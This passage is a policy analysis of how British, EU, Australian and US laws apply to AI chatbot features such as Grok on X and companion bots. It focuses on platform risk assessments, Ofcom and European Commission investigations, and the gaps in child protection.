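Services can also change before anyone reads the results. Ofcom did the fieldwork for its advertising audit in October and November 2025 and published the method the following July. Smaller, regular tests would help. Ofcom said in June that it would regularly check what social media and video services show to accounts for 13- to 17-year-olds. Every rating should include the test date and app version so that parents can tell whether it still applies.

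Rare harms are difficult to measure from outside, even with repeated testing. If 300 test accounts each spent a month on a server and no adult tried to groom any of them, the true rate could still be as high as one in 100 accounts a month. This is why the invented assessment depended on the company's own records. Real companies may refuse to share theirs, as X did with researchers who studied Grok.

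Regulators can require platforms to hand over data that researchers can only request. Meta, X and TikTok challenged Ofcom's demands for content moderation data, but a court ruled that they had failed to show the requests were disproportionately burdensome, according to Law360's *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands*. Ofcom could make such data more widely useful by publishing aggregate figures that don't identify anyone, such as how many children report unwanted contact and how long platforms take to respond.

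Thousands of developers may build products on a model, so its maker can't inspect them all, but it can watch for some of the worst requests. OpenAI says it scans its models' inputs and outputs for child sexual abuse material, including when other companies use them, unless a customer meets strict criteria for an exemption. That could catch someone using the invented bot to sexualise a child's photo, but not an adult who meets a child in the bot's channel and messages her.

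The developer has to assess the rest of the service, and the model's maker could require more thorough assessments for riskier products. A short form might be enough for a private homework helper, but a product that combined teenage users, photo uploads and public posting would need a full assessment before launch. The maker could state the conditions its own tests assumed, such as a private chat with a user whose age the system knows, so that developers know what they still have to test. It could then inspect the products with the most young users and cut off any developer who had lied on the form.

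## What the law requires when a platform adds an AI feature

Platforms in Britain and the largest platforms in the European Union must assess the risks of major new features, including AI features, before launching them. Most other laws on chatbots require particular safeguards but don't require anyone to assess the service where people will use the chatbots.

### The British test: who else can see it?

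Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) explains that the UK's Online Safety Act 2023 mainly covers three groups of services: search services, services that publish pornography, and user-to-user services, where people can encounter content that other users create or share. A chatbot that fits none of these descriptions is outside the Act.

Suppose a 16-year-old boy uploads a classmate's photo to a standalone chatbot and has it make a fake nude. If the chatbot doesn't search the internet or let users share content with each other, the company that runs it generally has no duty under the Act's illegal-content rules to prevent this.

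If he uses the same model in a group chat where other members see the same picture, the picture counts as user-generated content. The provider must have assessed the risk of such images beforehand and taken proportionate steps to stop people encountering them. It must also take the picture down swiftly once it knows the picture is there.

Only the company's duties change, because the boy commits an offence either way. Ofcom notes that possessing an intimate image of anyone under 18 is illegal, even if the image is artificial. If the standalone chatbot can generate pornography, its provider does have one relevant duty, to keep children out with effective age checks. Those checks might have stopped the boy, but they wouldn't protect the girl from an adult using the chatbot.

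Under this test, identical chatbot characters inside a social app can be treated differently depending on who created them. A service comes into scope if it lets users create chatbots for other people, according to Gordons' *Chatbots and the Online Safety Act* (2024), a law firm's summary of an open letter from Ofcom. A jealous boyfriend character written by another user is therefore covered. If the company's own staff had written the same character for private chats, its replies would appear to fall outside the illegal-content rules, even in an otherwise regulated app like Snapchat, because Ofcom applies the test to each kind of content as well as to the service. Similarly, an answer about suicide methods may be covered if the chatbot found it by searching the web, but not if the model composed it unaided.

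Section 20 of the Act requires a user-to-user service to let people report illegal content in which they appear, even if they don't use the service. This goes further than Discord's rules for bot developers, which only require a way for a bot's users to complain. But *The Online Safety Act* (Woodhouse, 2026), a briefing for MPs, points out that Ofcom can't resolve individual complaints, so the girl still depends on the platform to act.

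### Why Ofcom could investigate X but not the Grok app

Ofcom could investigate X because Grok posted its edited photos there, where other users could see them. It could not investigate the creation of illegal images on the standalone Grok service, because a picture made there in a private conversation isn't shared with other users. In February 2026 Ofcom said it was still considering a case against xAI, but only over age checks for pornography.

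Ofcom (2026) opened an investigation in January into whether Novi, a company with an AI companion service, had good enough age checks. GRC Report's *Ofcom Turns Up the Heat on AI & Platform Safety* puts the service's British audience at between 100,000 and 300,000 people. The investigation covers only whether children could get in, not how the companions interact with users.

Data protection law does not have this gap. The ICO, which made Snap redo its assessment of My AI, opened an investigation into both X and xAI in February. Ofcom says the ICO will examine how the companies developed Grok as well as how they deployed it, including whether they had safeguards against using people's personal data to make harmful images.

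### Assessing a change before it happens

Section 9 of the Online Safety Act requires a user-to-user service to assess the risk of illegal content, keep that assessment up to date, and carry out a further one before making any significant change to the service's design or operation. Section 11 sets a matching duty on risks to children for services that children are likely to use. Both assessments must consider who the users are, what the features let them do and how the company runs the service, so a model's refusal rate would not be enough on its own.

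Grok was already on X when these duties began, but its photo-editing feature came later. The risk assessment duty for illegal content took effect in March 2025 and the one for children in July, and the feature arrived that December. Given what it let users do to strangers' pictures, it is hard to call the feature an insignificant change.

The Act doesn't mention models, so it is less clear what it requires when a company puts a new model behind an existing chatbot. A new model that refuses fewer harmful requests could change the risk more than a new button would, but a company that updates its model every six weeks has an incentive to call each update minor.

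Ofcom opened its investigation of X on 12 January 2026 and narrowed it on 14 October. It is still examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risk of illegal content, including sexual images of children and non-consensual intimate images. It has stopped pursuing X's duties to assess risks to children, protect them from harmful content and handle complaints about that content, citing X's repairs to its age gate. Ofcom made no findings on those duties and may return to them.

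The narrower case still covers the worst images Grok produced, because they were illegal. But it does not cover whether X had thought about what its service, including Grok, might show a 14-year-old user. If Ofcom finds that X broke the law, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom would first have to issue a provisional decision and let X respond.

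### Bringing more chatbots into the Act

The Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April 2026, gives ministers the power to close the gap in the Online Safety Act that protected standalone Grok. The new Act does not make that change itself, so the government has to do it through regulations.

On 8 December the government opened a seven-week consultation on how to use the power. *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026), a Reuters report, says ministers want views only on how to close the gap. They propose a new category of AI services that Ofcom would oversee. *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026), an announcement by the culture department (DCMS), says the plans could also cover image, video and audio generators, and tools that act on a user's behalf. The consultation closes on 26 January 2027, and the government intends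 to lay regulations before Parliament later that year.

DCMS says the plans would require providers to assess how likely their service is to generate illegal material and to reduce that likelihood. The rules would cover a private chatbot that encouraged suicide, but might not cover one that coached a 14-year-old through a starvation diet, because such advice is often legal. Social networks already have to protect children from material that promotes eating disorders, so the new rules could place weaker duties on chatbot providers than on social networks.

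Stephenson Harwood, in *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws*, expects ministers to also use powers in the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026. That Act also provides a basis for a planned ban on social media for under-16s. A minister quoted in Smith's *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?* (2026) says the ban would apply to user-to-user platforms that exist for online interaction, let users post and have an algorithm. A private chatbot doesn't obviously fit that description.

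Other parts of the Crime and Policing Act more directly help people shown in intimate images. Platforms have 48 hours after a notification to remove intimate images shared without consent, and they must stop people uploading them again, according to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026), which describes the final text. The Act also creates offences aimed at tools that generate such images or child sexual abuse material. These offences apply to companies as well as individuals, according to Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026), so they can cover a tool's makers even if the tool has no audience.

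### What the EU requires of very large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act sets its strictest duties by size. They bind platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including X, Instagram and Snapchat. Three articles matter most for a new AI feature:

- Article 34 requires the platform to assess "systemic risks" every year, and again before it deploys any feature likely to have a critical impact on them. The risks include illegal content, gender-based violence, and harm to children or to people's mental health. The platform has to consider how its recommendations and moderation affect them.
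- Article 35 requires reasonable and effective measures against those risks, which can mean redesigning a feature.
- Article 42 requires the platform to send its reports to regulators and later publish a version of them.

This is the closest any of these laws comes to requiring a full assessment of where an AI tool is deployed. A proper report on Grok would have had to cover the public reply, the notification to the person in the photo and the chance that X would recommend the result, as well as which images Grok would generate.

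On 26 January 2026 the European Commission opened an investigation into, among other questions, whether X sent it a special ("ad hoc") risk report before deploying Grok's features, according to the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). The Commission also widened an older case about how X recommends posts. The Commission can order interim measures if X doesn't change enough, or accept commitments from X if it does, according to Bellissens's *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance* (2026).

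The investigation was still open on 3 December. Suzanne Vergnolle, who has studied X's compliance, reports that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a risk (Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*). One of them rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item".

Vergnolle concluded from the connections between X and Grok that Grok is either part of X's service or a system related to it, and that X should have assessed it either way. This seems right even if, as X might argue, Grok is another company's product. Article 34 expressly covers related systems. If it didn't, a platform could avoid the duty by having a sister company build its AI features.

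The case also shows that having the platform write its own assessment is a weakness in the law. Publication helped here because an outsider could read the reports and see what was missing, but this happened only after the harm.

### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act applies to companies that the Digital Services Act may not cover. It places duties on "providers", which put AI models or systems on the market, and "deployers", which use them. Since 2 August 2026, chatbots have had to tell people that they are AI, and companies have had to label deepfakes, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

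A ban on "nudification" tools followed on 2 December. It covers systems made to generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), it also covers systems that a company markets without reasonable safety measures against such use. The ban could apply to a standalone app like Grok's even if no one shares the images. Its scope will depend largely on what regulators and courts accept as "reasonable".

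The AI Act also requires companies to evaluate their most powerful general-purpose models and reduce any systemic risks, which is mostly work on the model itself. When a company builds such a model into a very large platform, one of the Act's introductory notes (recital 118) presumes that the platform's own risk assessment covers this requirement, unless significant new risks emerge. This avoids duplicate paperwork, but it relies on platforms including their AI features in their reports, and X did not include Grok.

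### Australia and the United States

Australia has two sets of rules that affect children's use of chatbots. One is a set of industry codes registered by eSafety, which apply to AI companions from March 2026. They require services to keep children away from sexual conversations and from material that encourages self-harm, suicide or disordered eating. The codes bind the service that offers the chatbot, even if another company made the model. A service must assess how likely it is to expose children to this material, but the codes deal mainly with content rather than with contact between users, such as an adult befriending a child in an image bot's channel.

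Since 10 December 2025, social media platforms in Australia have also had to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts. The rule applies only to platforms where users interact socially with each other, so it can keep a 14-year-old off X, where Grok replies in public, but not off a private chatbot. It also does not cover every shared space. eSafety's initial list of restricted platforms included Instagram, Snapchat and X but not Discord, where a 13-year-old can use an image bot among strangers.

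In the United States, the main rules come from the states. California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, has applied since January 2026. Operators must have a procedure for responding to users who mention suicide. If they know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user to take a break at least every three hours and use reasonable measures to prevent sexually explicit images. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires a similar procedure for users of any age and regular reminders that the companion isn't human. Both laws apply to the company that offers the companion, so they usually wouldn't cover a company that only supplies the model to other developers.

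Since May 2026, the federal Take It Down Act has required platforms that host users' posts to remove intimate images, including those made with AI, within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown.

| Law | Who has to comply | Must they assess the deployment surface? |
|---|---|---|
| UK Online Safety Act | User-to-user and search services | Yes, including before a significant change |
| EU Digital Services Act, Articles 34, 35 and 42 | Very large platforms and search engines | Yes, every year and before a critical new feature |
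| EU AI Act | Model makers, app providers and deployers | Mostly no |
| Australian codes | Services that offer the chatbot | Partly, for harmful material |
| Australian under-16 rule | Social media platforms | No |
| California's SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | No, though they must report on suicide prevention from July 2027 |
| New York's companion law | Operators of companion chatbots | No |
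| US Take It Down Act | Platforms that host users' posts | No |

A company could comply fully with both American chatbot laws and still put a companion at the top of every teenager's contact list, or recommend the characters that make users feel guilty about leaving.

### How regulators have enforced risk assessments

Britain has the most experience checking these assessments. In the first year, supervised services sent Ofcom 104 records, 72 on illegal content and 32 on children, totalling more than 10,000 pages (Katten's *New Year, New Risk Assessment*).

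Snapchat's risk assessment was one of the poor ones. It didn't give an overall risk level for every kind of priority illegal content, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications closed compliance remediation with Snap*. Ofcom also thought it misjudged how likely illegal content was to occur. Snap revised the assessment, but the new version didn't resolve the problems. Ofcom then offered "compliance remediation", a last chance to fix them without a formal investigation, and Snap reassessed every category of harm. Ofcom's *Snap Inc's compliance assurances* (2026) records the case as closed on 15 January. Of the 11 platforms that Ofcom reviewed in 2025, only Snapchat went through this process.

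The case was about illegal content across Snapchat, not about My AI, and most of My AI's private replies probably wouldn't have come under the illegal-content duties. Still, the case suggests that Snap's trouble with the ICO was not an isolated incident, since two regulators separately had to send back its risk assessments.

On 6 October 2026, Ofcom opened its first investigation of Meta under the Act, which also concerns a non-AI feature. Ofcom is examining whether Meta properly assessed Instants, an Instagram feature for disappearing content, before launching it in May (Fox, 2026, *Ofcom opens first investigation into Meta under Online Safety Act*). The investigation covers illegal content and risks to children. Meta says it briefed Ofcom before the launch and that Instants blocks screenshots and forwarding (Free Press Journal, *Meta's Instagram Instant Feature Under Investigation For Risk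 Checks*).

Ofcom's decision on Instants could still matter a great deal for AI features. If it decides that safeguards and a briefing can't replace a proper assessment, platforms will find it harder to launch a chatbot or photo editor first and write the assessment later. The case also doesn't seem to depend on proving that Instants hurt anyone.

On 3 December, the European Commission reached a preliminary view against Meta over scam advertisements. It said Meta had not properly assessed how severe or likely the risk was, or studied particular tactics that scammers used repeatedly, such as AI-made videos of public figures. The risk had stayed largely unchanged through four annual reports, according to *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). Meta can still respond. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover. The case concerns adverts, not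 an AI feature, but the same standard would be demanding for a chatbot. A regulator that expected Meta to analyse individual scams would hardly accept a sentence saying that "users may attempt to misuse image generation".

### Do rules made for social media fit chatbots?

In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Alex Ambrose (2026) of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, argues that legislators are reusing a bad plan from social media. Many chatbot bills copy its age checks, content restrictions and bans, Ambrose says, though the two kinds of product are very different. Age checks on everyone would inconvenience adults and force companies to collect more personal data. With nearly 100 state bills introduced by August 2026, companies might also face differing state rules that do little for children.

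Lauro Fava, of the law firm Pinsent Masons, thinks that chatbots would need tailored rules and that these would complicate the UK's Online Safety Act, which he already considers too prescriptive. In the US, Meta agreed to new safeguards this summer in an $18 billion settlement with states, but experts told the Associated Press that those protections can't easily be applied to AI because young people use it differently (Broadband Breakfast's *A Reckoning on Social Media Addiction Came Late for Many Kids* (2026)).

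The objection is persuasive for some rules. A duty to take down a post doesn't help a girl whose AI companion has spent four months encouraging her in private to give up her friends. There may be no single message to remove, and nobody else can see the conversation to report it.

A duty to assess risk, by contrast, leaves each provider to identify the risks of its own product. The provider of a private AI companion would look at long conversations and emotional dependence, while X would look at public replies and recommendations. Ambrose wants targeted safeguards for documented harms, including rules for conversations about suicide, which requires first finding out where those harms occur.

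The British government answers that the current rules are inconsistent. As DCMS points out, two chatbots that pose similar risks can have different duties today only because one searches the internet or lets users share its replies. In its consultation, the government also asks what the new services should have to do, which leaves room for the tailored rules that Fava thinks necessary. The argument that chatbots and social networks are different products is also much weaker when a chatbot sits inside a social network, as with Grok on X, whose pictures were both a chatbot's output and social media posts.

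Instead of age checks, Ambrose proposes a "child flag" that parents could switch on once for a whole device. Apps with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag and block the child from that content. This would collect less data than checking everyone's identity, and it would be less work for parents than setting up supervision in each app, which few of them do. But it would miss children whose parents never switch it on, and it couldn't help a girl whose photo an adult uploads from an unflagged phone.
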